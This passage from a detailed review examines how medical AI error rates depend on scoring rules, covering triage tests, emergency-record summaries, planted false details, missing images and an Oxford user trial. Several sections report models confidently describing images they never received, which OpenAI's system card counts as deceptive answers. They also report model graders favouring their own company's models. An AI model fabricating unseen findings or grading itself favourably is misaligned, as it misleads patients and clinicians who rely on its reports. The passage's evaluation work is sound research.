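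Such disagreement is normal. In a study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 50 clinicians rated psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Agreement was much higher in the ChatGPT Health study, possibly because the three physicians used the same set of guidelines.

Rescoring the published responses shows how far these two decisions go without changing a word of any answer:

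| Change | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| Leave out symptom-only asthma | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Leave out symptom-only asthma, add the textbook emergencies | 18 of 176 | 10% |
| Leave out all asthma, add the textbook emergencies | 5 of 160 | 3% |

The 10% figure is the easiest of the lower ones to defend. The 3% figure requires disregarding a patient whose blood results showed that he was in danger.

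Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the scoring rule, since a reply can inform the user appropriately without giving the right triage level. One of the failed ketoacidosis responses warned that the condition could progress and told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if she kept vomiting. It counts as under-triage in the ChatGPT Health study, but a grader using OpenAI's rule might pass it. In the replication, a grader who had to assign a triage level to the free-text answers failed half of them, but one who checked only whether they made the need for urgent care clear could pass most of that half.

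The answer format also has a large effect, but the replication doesn't show that it changes the gap in a consistent direction. If ChatGPT Health had been allowed to answer freely, it might have given safer advice and still scored worse.

Researchers could measure the effect of the scoring rule with fairly little work. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their responses and OpenAI published HealthBench, so anyone can apply the emergency-referral criteria to the 64 original emergency responses. Conversely, OpenAI could have physicians assign a triage level to gpt-5-thinking's replies in the urgent set. The 0.4% would be much less reassuring if the physicians rated many of the passing replies as "see a doctor tomorrow".

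## Clinicians checking summaries of emergency department records

Triage tests depend on physicians' judgement of how urgent a case is. Summaries of medical records are easier to check because reviewers can compare each statement with the notes. Most of the errors they find are omissions or statements that the notes don't support (faithfulness hallucinations).

Williams and colleagues checked summaries by two early models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They randomly chose 100 of 202,059 eligible visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. Each model turned the doctor's note into a discharge summary, with instructions to add nothing that was not in the note. Two residents in emergency medicine reviewed every summary independently and settled disagreements by consensus, with help from a senior physician if they needed it. These are the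 shares of summaries with at least one error of each kind:

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would make errors. The study is still useful because it counted three kinds of error separately in real emergency records.

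An error counted as an inaccuracy, not a hallucination, if the note contained the correct information. One summary described a patient as a former smoker when, according to the note, the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. The hallucinations included follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the note. An omission was information from the note that the reviewers thought should have been in the summary but wasn't. One summary left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose, and another left out that a patient's chest pain was different this time because it was constant.

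Other researchers define hallucination differently. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23–25% for small models summarising reports of clot removal after a stroke. The most common error, at 45% of the hallucinations, was naming the wrong side of the body for the blood vessel. Williams and colleagues would have called that an inaccuracy if the report gave the correct side.

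### What improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The falls in hallucinations and inaccuracies are too large to be due to chance, but the change in omissions could be. With 100 summaries per model, the data are compatible with anything from about 17 percentage points fewer summaries with omissions to 11 points more.

Some of the fall in hallucinations may come from length. GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235 words, compared with 370 for GPT-3.5-turbo, so they had fewer places for an error. If errors occurred at random and at a constant rate per word, then

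errors per word = −ln(1 − share of summaries affected) / length in words.

GPT-3.5-turbo produced about 2.8 hallucinations per 1,000 words and GPT-4 about 2.3, a fall of only a sixth, but inaccuracies per word fell by more than 60%. GPT-4 was therefore clearly better at copying facts correctly, though perhaps only slightly less likely to add information that wasn't in the record.

GPT-4's omission result also looks a little better when summary length is considered. It left out relevant information about as often as its predecessor while using 36% fewer words, so it must have been better at selecting relevant content. But the next doctor still needs the missing information, however short the summary is.

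### How many errors could have harmed a patient

A senior emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and three of the 122 errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more.

Williams and colleagues did not publish the full distribution in the main paper, but their counts, averages and standard deviations almost determine it, because the scores are whole numbers. The ten inaccuracies, for example, had an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 1.25, which is only possible with two scores of 3, one of 1 and seven of 0. The same reasoning gives narrow ranges for the other two kinds:

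| | Errors in 100 summaries | Average harm score | Errors with any potential for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 | 8–9 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 20–25 |

So somewhat more than a quarter of the errors could have harmed someone, and about two thirds of those were omissions.

The error with the highest score, a 6, was a hallucination. GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was "likely due to a stroke" when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two serious errors were omissions, each scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

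The research method partly caused the stroke error. The university had removed identifying details from the notes, which left gaps, and GPT-4 filled one of them with a diagnosis. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations arose this way. Others were invented instructions, such as when to return to the emergency department, and were often appropriate for the patient. When Williams and colleagues excluded both groups, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

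Excluding the redacted gaps is fair because a hospital would use its original notes, although doctors do leave notes unfinished. GPT-4 also made up details of specialist follow-up 11 times. These errors are harder to excuse because a family doctor who read such a summary might assume that someone had already booked the appointment.

The rate of serious harm is hard to estimate from this study because one physician did all the harm scoring and the sample was small. Three affected summaries in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.5%. The researchers also excluded patients who were admitted to the hospital, as the man with the tight chest almost certainly would have been, so the sample contains few cases like his. Only 16 of the 100 patients had a triage rating of "emergent".

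### Why omissions are hard to count

The residents agreed less often about omissions (91.9%) than about hallucinations (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%). The published test statistic implies that these percentages cover ten sections in each of 200 summaries, and they are high partly because most sections had no error. Two reviewers who each flagged 6% of sections at random would agree about 89% of the time, so agreement on omissions was not much better than chance. This makes sense because doctors differ about what a summary needs.

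The number of omissions counted also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for them. Williams and colleagues found 0.64 omissions per GPT-4 summary. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports 5.6 per summary in 25 hospital admissions. Its software learns which sentences from a record clinicians tend to include in their own summaries, then lists the important ones that a model's summary lacks. Two clinicians reviewed these candidates, and an omission counted if at least one of them confirmed it. A hospital stay produces far more notes than an emergency visit, which must explain some of the difference. But reviewers with a list of candidates will also confirm omissions they would have missed on their own. In the same 25 admissions, a different method built on language models led to only 3.3 confirmed omissions per summary.

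A language model used as the grader may miss omissions, because it can look up a statement that is in the summary but has nothing to look up when a statement is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this "omission blindness". Clinicians do find omissions when asked to look for them. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an omission rate of 3.45% from the study by Asgari and colleagues, more than twice the hallucination rate in that study.

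### Newer models and other documents

Nobody appears to have repeated the Williams study by giving a 2025 or 2026 model the same kind of emergency notes and having clinicians count the same three errors by the same rules. There is therefore no measured trend for summaries of emergency records after GPT-4. The university still has a large store of notes, so repeating the study with the same 100 visits should be feasible, preferably without the redacted gaps.

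The closest recent study, from the same university, is *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o wrote the single sentence that opens an emergency doctor's note, using records from the patient's previous hospital stay. For 99 visits, emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's sentence with the original doctor's, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated GPT-4o's sentences 4.18 for accuracy and the doctors' 3.40. For completeness, the scores were 3.69 and 3.25.

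These ratings can't be converted into error rates, and they may favor the model. The reviewers judged both sentences against the old records, but the original doctor had also met the patient, so a true detail from the bedside could look unsupported. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the doctor and the model were describing different complaints, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Overall preferences were also closer than the accuracy scores, with 50 for GPT-4o, 38 for the doctors and 11 ties.

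In the researchers' early tests, GPT-4o often treated events from earlier visits as part of the current one when the prompt included no examples. This is a worrying kind of faithfulness hallucination, because reporting an old heart attack as a current one could mislead the whole team. To address this, the researchers added three similar cases to each prompt.

Evidence on handovers is mixed. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written and physician-written notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. The model's notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.50 for the physicians' notes, and the evaluation found no critical safety risks. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a model in Taiwan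 that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to check every note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

Discharge letters show a pattern similar to the one Williams and colleagues found. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of letters at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians, who did not know who had written each letter, rated the model's letters as equally correct, less complete and more concise than the physicians'. The total scores were the same because higher ratings for concision offset lower ratings for completeness. However, both reviewers of a letter fully trusted it for 95.5% of the physicians' letters and 85.3% of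 the model's. For a patient who needs the missing information, this difference in trust is more relevant than the total score.

The study of 100 emergency visits did not measure errors in physicians' summaries, so its 33% error-free rate can't show whether GPT-4 did worse than a physician would have. Ye and colleagues also cite a separate study by Williams and others that made this comparison for hospital discharge summaries. Model-written summaries averaged 2.91 errors, and physicians' summaries averaged 1.82.

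Broader judgements have produced more favourable results. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians rated 97 of 104 summaries of hospital records as clinically accurate. A reviewer who asks whether a summary is accurate overall may well accept a small addition that a section-by-section check would record. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed risks to patients. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes the evidence from emergency departments as comparatively limited for software that drafts notes from conversations.

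### Inference or fabrication

Doctors' notes contain conclusions as well as facts, and a model that writes notes has to draw some conclusions itself. *AgenticSum* (2026) counts any statement without explicit support in the source as a hallucination. In the Augnito study, *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% under a more lenient rule that allows for medical inference.

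The paper illustrates this with a man who has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen daily:

| Statement | What the conversation contained | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes lisinopril | He takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucination | Supported |
| He has peptic ulcer disease | Typical symptoms and a planned test for ulcer-causing bacteria | Hallucination | Supported |
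| He is alert and in no acute distress | No such finding | Hallucination | Supported |
| Consider a specialist if symptoms persist | No mention of a specialist | Hallucination | Supported |
| He is allergic to sulfonamides | He is allergic to penicillin | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The strict grader was wrong about lisinopril, since the two names refer to the same drug. Whether the ulcer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition, though most doctors would probably accept it as a working diagnosis. Augnito changed the instructions, added medical reference data and let the grader search the whole conversation, all at once. The 26-point fall therefore reflects both corrected grading mistakes and a looser definition, and the paper doesn't report how much each contributed.

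The third and fourth statements are more troubling. The paper defends "in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed conversation contains no vital signs. The other statement mentions a specialist, and Williams and colleagues counted invented specialist follow-up as a hallucination.

The evidence that the lenient grader still catches fabrications is also thin. The paper gives two examples, the sulfonamide allergy and a family history of colorectal cancer, but neither appears in the sample note printed in its appendix. That note does contain an unsupported "15 pack-year" smoking history, which means the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years. The man said only that he had smoked for about 15 years, and the paper's comparison of claims doesn't mention the discrepancy.

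A better rule for emergency records would allow inferences about diagnosis but require explicit support for any reported event. Augnito's lenient grader partly does this, because it must flag any drug or test that the conversation never mentions. It should catch errors like the one in the Williams study, where GPT-4 wrongly said a patient had received nitroglycerin spray. It has no similar requirement for examination findings, and reporting a reassuring examination that nobody performed could easily delay care.

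### Keywords and severity in chest X-rays

The method of detection can change a rate as much as the definition does. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models three questions about each of 856 chest X-rays and measured errors in two ways. First, a program searched each answer for the names of 12 abnormalities, ignored those the answer ruled out, and compared the rest with labels taken from the radiologist's report. The whole answer counted as a hallucination if it added or missed an abnormality. Second, Google's Gemini graded the severity of errors in answers from five of the models.

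| Model | Any error, by keyword | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 46.8% (by keyword) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 80.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT has the second-lowest error rate when a keyword program counts the errors, but the second-highest rate of dangerous errors when Gemini judges them. Its dangerous-error rate is higher than its keyword rate for errors of any kind. This is possible because the two methods detect different things. Gemini could recognise faulty reasoning or a finding on the wrong side of the chest, while the keyword program could not.

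Gemini also raised many false alarms. Wang and Li compared its judgments on 210 answers with those of two of the paper's co-authors, who had training in clinical informatics. Gemini flagged 34 of the 38 answers in which the human reviewers found no hallucination. Its F1 score was 0.907, but flagging all 210 answers would have scored 0.901. Severity ratings matched within one level for 97% of answers, but the scale had only three levels, so "moderate" counted as a match for "dangerous". The keyword program agreed with the reviewers much better, with an F1 of 0.959, though only for extra and missing findings.

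The type of question affected the keyword rate more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.1's rate was 30% for yes-or-no questions about one finding, 87% for descriptions of the whole image and 97% for differential diagnoses. A differential diagnosis lists possible explanations, so even a good one names conditions that the patient doesn't have. The overall rate of 71% is the average of the three and would have been lower if the researchers had asked more yes-or-no questions.

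Still, the errors about normal X-rays are hard to dismiss. Judged by keywords, 89% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers about these X-rays contained an error, as did 54% of GPT-5.1's. If a model reports a collapsed lung that isn't there, a doctor could insert a chest tube the patient doesn't need.

### A 29% rate from a model's own checks

In a study by Ye and colleagues, Meditron-7B, a small open medical model, wrote discharge summaries for 25 patients. A second model, trained to compare each sentence with the patient's record, flagged 45 of the 154 sentences (29%) as containing hallucinations. No physician confirmed them, and Ye and colleagues properly call the result a screening estimate.

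They had tested this detector on records into which another model had inserted errors. It found 83.5% of the errors, and 81.2% of the sentences it flagged were really wrong. If 40% of the test sentences contained an error, which was the default setting for inserting them, the detector must have wrongly flagged about 13% of the correct sentences. Applying those figures to Meditron-7B gives

0.29 = 0.835 × t + 0.13 × (1 − t),

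so the true rate t would be about 23%. Even a perfect set of summaries would have appeared to contain 13% hallucinations.

The correction assumes that the detector works as well on real summaries as on inserted errors, but there is good reason to doubt this. The detector classified 38 of the 45 flagged sentences as invented facts, the type it identified worst in the earlier test (F1 of 0.11). Ye and colleagues describe one false alarm in which it flagged intravenous fluids as unsupported because the record documented the treatment only indirectly. Several of the 38 could be similar false alarms.

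Asgari and colleagues' hallucination rate of 1.47% is also a share of sentences, but clinicians checked them. The roughly twentyfold difference between this rate and Meditron-7B's is surely due partly to Meditron-7B being a weak model and partly to the detector. A physician could find out how much the detector contributes by reading the 45 flagged sentences, and a sample of the other 109, against the patients' records.

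## Experiments that plant a false detail or withhold information

Ye and colleagues inserted errors into patient records to test software that searches for them. Other researchers alter the question given to a model. They add one false detail to a sound case, or remove something the answer depends on, and count how often the model elaborates on the false detail or fills in the missing information instead of pointing out the problem. Because the researchers made the change, they know what problem a good answer should mention. If they also ask the unaltered question, they can tell how many errors the change caused.

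### Invented tests, signs and diseases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai published a large experiment of this kind in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, they wrote 300 queries, each with one made-up detail, such as a lab test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six chatbots had hallucination rates of 50% to 82%. One answer described the nonexistent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

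The researchers then added a one-line warning to the prompt that some of the information might be inaccurate. EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* gives the average rate as 66% without the warning and 44% with it. On those averages, the warning cut errors by a third, although one of the senior researchers says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that it cut them "nearly in half".

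Developers can also lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but there is little reason to expect this to help. A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, so if a model's most likely reply is to explain serum neurostatin, it will give that explanation more consistently.

The averages cover all 300 cases, not only emergencies, and they don't measure whether the advice was safe. Suppose the man with the tight chest adds that a doctor once found a "cardiac spiral sign", which is made up. A reply that explains the sign but tells him to call an ambulance would count as a hallucination, while one that says the sign doesn't exist but tells him to see a doctor tomorrow would pass.

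Treating all elaborations alike also hides how serious each one is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, included 45 questions about non-existent things in a test of orthodontic advice and sorted the errors by what a clinician might do as a result. They point out that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol have very different consequences. Errors on emergency questions need to be sorted in the same way.

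A model could also get a perfect score by rejecting every unfamiliar term, which would be a problem in medicine because some obscure terms are real. Levine's sign, a clenched fist held over the chest, sounds no more real than the cardiac spiral sign, but doctors associate it with heart attacks. A good test should include real but obscure terms, especially when it is used to evaluate a warning that makes models more likely to question terms.

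Models can do much better with other kinds of falsehood. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) tested questions containing misinformation in several high-risk fields, and the best model, Qwen3 (80B), averaged 94.7% accuracy after the researchers excluded meaningless responses. GPT-5 was also consistently accurate. Models may have done better here than in Omar's study because a false claim about a real drug contradicts what they have learned, while an invented word does not. But the two studies also used different models and scoring, so this is only a guess.

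General ratings of answer quality can miss a model's failure to correct a patient's false assumption. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's answers to real patients' questions scored 4.13 on average, compared with 3.20 for social workers' answers. But physicians noticed that when a question was based on a false assumption, models often answered it without correcting the assumption.

### False reassurance earlier in the conversation

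Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, include a case very similar to the man's. In the original conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the chatbot responds that they should call emergency services. In the altered version, the chatbot's earlier reply attributes the symptoms to stress or fatigue and suggests resting at home. The user agrees and asks for the best way to rest. To pass, the model has to contradict what appears to be its own earlier advice.

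The two criteria that a language model drafted for this case required a response to advise medical attention if symptoms persist and not to recommend home rest alone. Physicians kept the second but changed the first to require urging emergency care for a possible heart attack. A model could have met both draft criteria by telling the user to rest and to see a doctor if the pain continued.

The full test has 4,695 samples. Some are altered HealthBench conversations, and others are questions about published case reports that ask for something the report doesn't contain, such as a fictitious tumour index. The hallucination rate is the share of physician-checked criteria that a model's answers fail:

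| Model | Conversations | Case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 | 51.3% | 62.4% |

Claude's combined rate was 29.1%, the lowest of any model, but the combined figures imply that only about 30% of the criteria came from conversations. The 16.5% failure rate for conversations is more relevant to someone typing a question into a chatbot. That rate is the share of criteria failed, and with about four criteria per sample, anywhere from 17% to roughly 70% of answers could have failed at least one.

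The ranking also has weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, and both were among the models tested. Lu and colleagues didn't score severity or report emergencies separately, so the chest-pain case shows how the test works but not how often models fail in emergencies.

### Deleting part of the message

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench Consensus and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four 2026 models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then replied. An answer failed if it was confident and definitive, as if nothing were missing.

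Language models from the same four companies graded all the answers, and two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 without knowing which model had written them. These are the failure rates they gave:

| Grader | All 50 sampled answers | 28 answers where the cut removed needed clinical information |
|---|---|---|
| Four models (average) | 24% | 21% |
| More lenient clinician | 30% | 32% |
| Stricter clinician | 48% | 54% |

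The two clinicians disagreed a lot, so the true failure rate is unclear, but both found more failures than the average model grader did. The gap was wider where the missing information mattered. Afrasyab, a physician, decided which removed information mattered, and outside reviewers should check those decisions.

Automatic deletion is also crude. Of the 33 different messages behind the sample, 14 were still answerable after the cut and 24 stopped in the middle of a word. Real omissions may well be harder to notice, because someone who forgets to mention that he takes blood thinners leaves no broken word to show that text is missing.

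The choice of grader also affected the ranking. Graders tended to rate models from their own company more favourably, and excluding graders from a model's own company changed which model appeared overconfident least often. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's use of GPT-4.1 to grade its own models on HealthBench. The bias should affect comparisons between two OpenAI models less than comparisons between an OpenAI model and a competitor's.

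A question can sometimes be answered even when information is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) uses clinical scoring systems to test whether models can tell when this is the case. Suppose a score of four or more sends a patient to hospital, and a patient has five points before an outstanding blood test that can only add points. The patient goes to hospital whatever the result. If the patient has three points and the test could add two, the decision depends on the result. Models often failed to tell these situations apart because they assumed a plausible value for the missing item and didn't consider unlikely ones.

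In an emergency, asking for unnecessary details and guessing at missing ones are both dangerous. A man who reports a tight chest has given enough information to justify an ambulance, and a model that first asks about his cholesterol wastes time. But if someone has swallowed "a few" painkillers and doesn't say which, a model that assumes a common drug at a common dose could give false reassurance.

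Letting models ask for more information, rather than only decide or abstain, may help only partly. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested models on 200 sets of incomplete evidence, letting them decide, ask for more information or refer the case to a clinician. For Qwen, the model they analysed most closely, the option to ask prevented some wrong decisions but also some correct ones. Giving Qwen selected further information changed how readily it decided more clearly than it changed its accuracy. A chatbot that asks good questions could therefore become more confident without becoming much more reliable.

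### Images that nobody supplied

The biggest measured improvement between generations comes from a test outside medicine. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a test of questions about scientific charts, and counted how often a model gave a deceptive answer, for example by answering as if it had seen the chart. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. Both models took the same test, so differences in the questions can't explain the drop.

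OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this kind of situation by removing important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the test a weak guide to other kinds of missing information. Failures on the charts fell almost tenfold. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable or poorly specified questions, the rate at which the model properly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%, which means that failures to abstain fell by about a sixth.

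The improvement also did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was initially more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed the format instead of stating that it had no image. A medical app that requires a diagnosis code or a triage letter could create the same conflict.

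Medical examples suggest that the training did not fully carry over. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers removed the image from a multiple-choice question about a bowel condition. GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all named the condition anyway, even when "Unknown" was one of the options. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, correctly declined to answer, but it said it couldn't view images, which is false.

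The newer models' reasoning training may be partly responsible. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about legal chatbots, cites research by AbstentionBench's creators in which such training reduced abstention by 24% on average. If so, some of the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking reversed a decline in earlier reasoning models.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions, in medicine and other fields, about images that were not provided. On average, the models confidently described image details more than 60% of the time. Some newer versions did so more often than the models they replaced. This average doesn't contradict OpenAI's 9%, because it covers several companies' models, different questions and some settings with little or no reasoning, but it does mean that 9% should not be treated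 as typical.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. One kind was an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model mostly diagnosed serious diseases, and a major heart attack was among the most common diagnoses, but "normal" was also a frequent answer across the five kinds of image. If the man's ECG failed to upload, an invented heart attack would send him to hospital, where he should be, but an invented normal result could keep him at home.

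Checking only the final diagnosis would miss many of these fabrications. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), GPT-5 mini received a blank picture instead of the ECG of a patient with complete heart block, in which electrical signals don't pass from the heart's upper chambers to its lower ones. It made up detailed ECG findings and still reached the right diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six image tests when they had no images. The models could get most of the answers from either the wording of the questions or knowledge of the tests.

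Models can invent findings more often when they are given an image without the patient's history. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports invented findings in 849 of 1,260 assessments (67%) with clinical context and 1,026 of 1,260 (81%) without it.

### How often real messages contain such details

These experiments measure susceptibility, or what a model does once the false detail is there. To estimate how often it would happen in use, one also needs to know how common such details are:

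share of messages with an elaborated falsehood = share containing a falsehood × rate of elaboration.

At Omar's average rate of 66%, models would elaborate on a falsehood in about one urgent message in 150 if one in 100 contained an invented term, and in about one in 15,000 if one in 10,000 did. Only some of those answers would change what the person did. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classifies Omar's design as not mimicking real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation.

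Comparing models is more useful, because the unknown share cancels out. If a new model elaborates on the false detail half as often as the old one in the same cases, it should do better in real use, provided real falsehoods resemble the planted ones.

Emergencies may make false details more common, but this is conjecture. A panicking parent could misread the strength on a medicine bottle, and a neighbour could garble what a paramedic said. Emergencies could also make false details less common, because frightened people may write short messages about what they can see and feel, leaving out obscure lab tests. Missing information is probably a bigger problem than invented diseases. Real mistakes are also likely to be plausible, such as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and a model can't detect a plausible wrong dose the way it might detect a nonsense word.

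There is better evidence that the wording of an urgent message could matter. heise online's *Medical False Statements* describes a 2026 study by Omar's group in which models accepted false claims more often when the prompt warned of serious medical consequences or cited a senior clinician. People in an emergency may well write such things, or repeat a relative's view that the symptoms are nothing serious. The models accepted false claims least often in text written in the style of the discussion site Reddit, at about 9% in the basic prompts, and more often in clinical notes. The cases in Omar's 2025 experiment resembled clinical notes, so its 66% may be too high for messages from the public.

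Poison centres might be able to measure how often callers give false details, and of what kinds, by comparing what callers first said they had swallowed with what the packet or a blood test later showed. Researchers could then plant false details of the same kinds and at the same rates.

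## Trials in which people use the chatbot

In a vignette test, the model receives the whole case and a grader reads the whole answer. A person who asks a chatbot for help has to decide what to type, understand the reply and act on it, and the chatbot may not help if any of these steps goes wrong. The man with the tight chest might not mention the sweating because the room is warm. He might read that his symptoms could come from his heart or from acid reflux, and decide it is reflux. He might also understand that he should call an ambulance and still wait. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that people in experiments had weaker intentions to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, though this evidence is mostly about what people intended to do rather than what they did.

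People who use the model can also do better than it does alone, because they may notice a mistake or already know the answer. Only a trial with real users can show whether they do better or worse overall.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Participants read a scenario written as if they had the symptoms themselves. They then chose between self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

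The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). Three doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group produced 600 responses, with at most two from any participant.

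The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. These are the results with and without a user:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
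| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people without one (the control group). The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that slightly under half of the control group's responses named a relevant condition. The control group was also more likely to name a condition on the doctors' list of dangerous ones.

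The chatbots made no detectable difference to whether people chose the right course of action, which matters more in an emergency than naming the disease. About 43% of all responses were right. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed an improvement of 5 percentage points, but not one of 15. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. GPT-4o's users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several models.

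These percentages cover all ten scenarios, so they are not under-triage rates for emergencies. The participants were healthy people who were paid £2.25 and had a full description of the symptoms on the screen. Real patients have more reason to concentrate, but they have no text to copy from and may be frightened. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out stress and urgency, and it is hard to guess which way those would change the results.

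### Where the conversations went wrong

The table shows two drops of roughly similar size. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only 69% of conversations with users. Users then named one in under 34.5% of their final answers.

Much of the first loss occurred because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One user given the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

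The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants lived in the UK.

The most worrying example involved the subarachnoid haemorrhage. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding, which may explain the different advice. But the symptoms they both reported also fit meningitis, and a doctor would not have told either of them to lie down in a dark room.

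The second loss happened after the model had given the right answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. This is understandable, since a list of possible causes is of little use to someone who can't tell which are likely or dangerous.

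Some of the second loss could come from the scoring. A program compared each answer with the doctors' list and allowed up to 20% of the characters to differ, so "bleed on the brain" would probably not have matched "subarachnoid haemorrhage". However, the program agreed closely with manual scoring in a sample of 200 answers, so scoring errors can explain only a small part of the gap.

### Why simulated patients did not reproduce the problem

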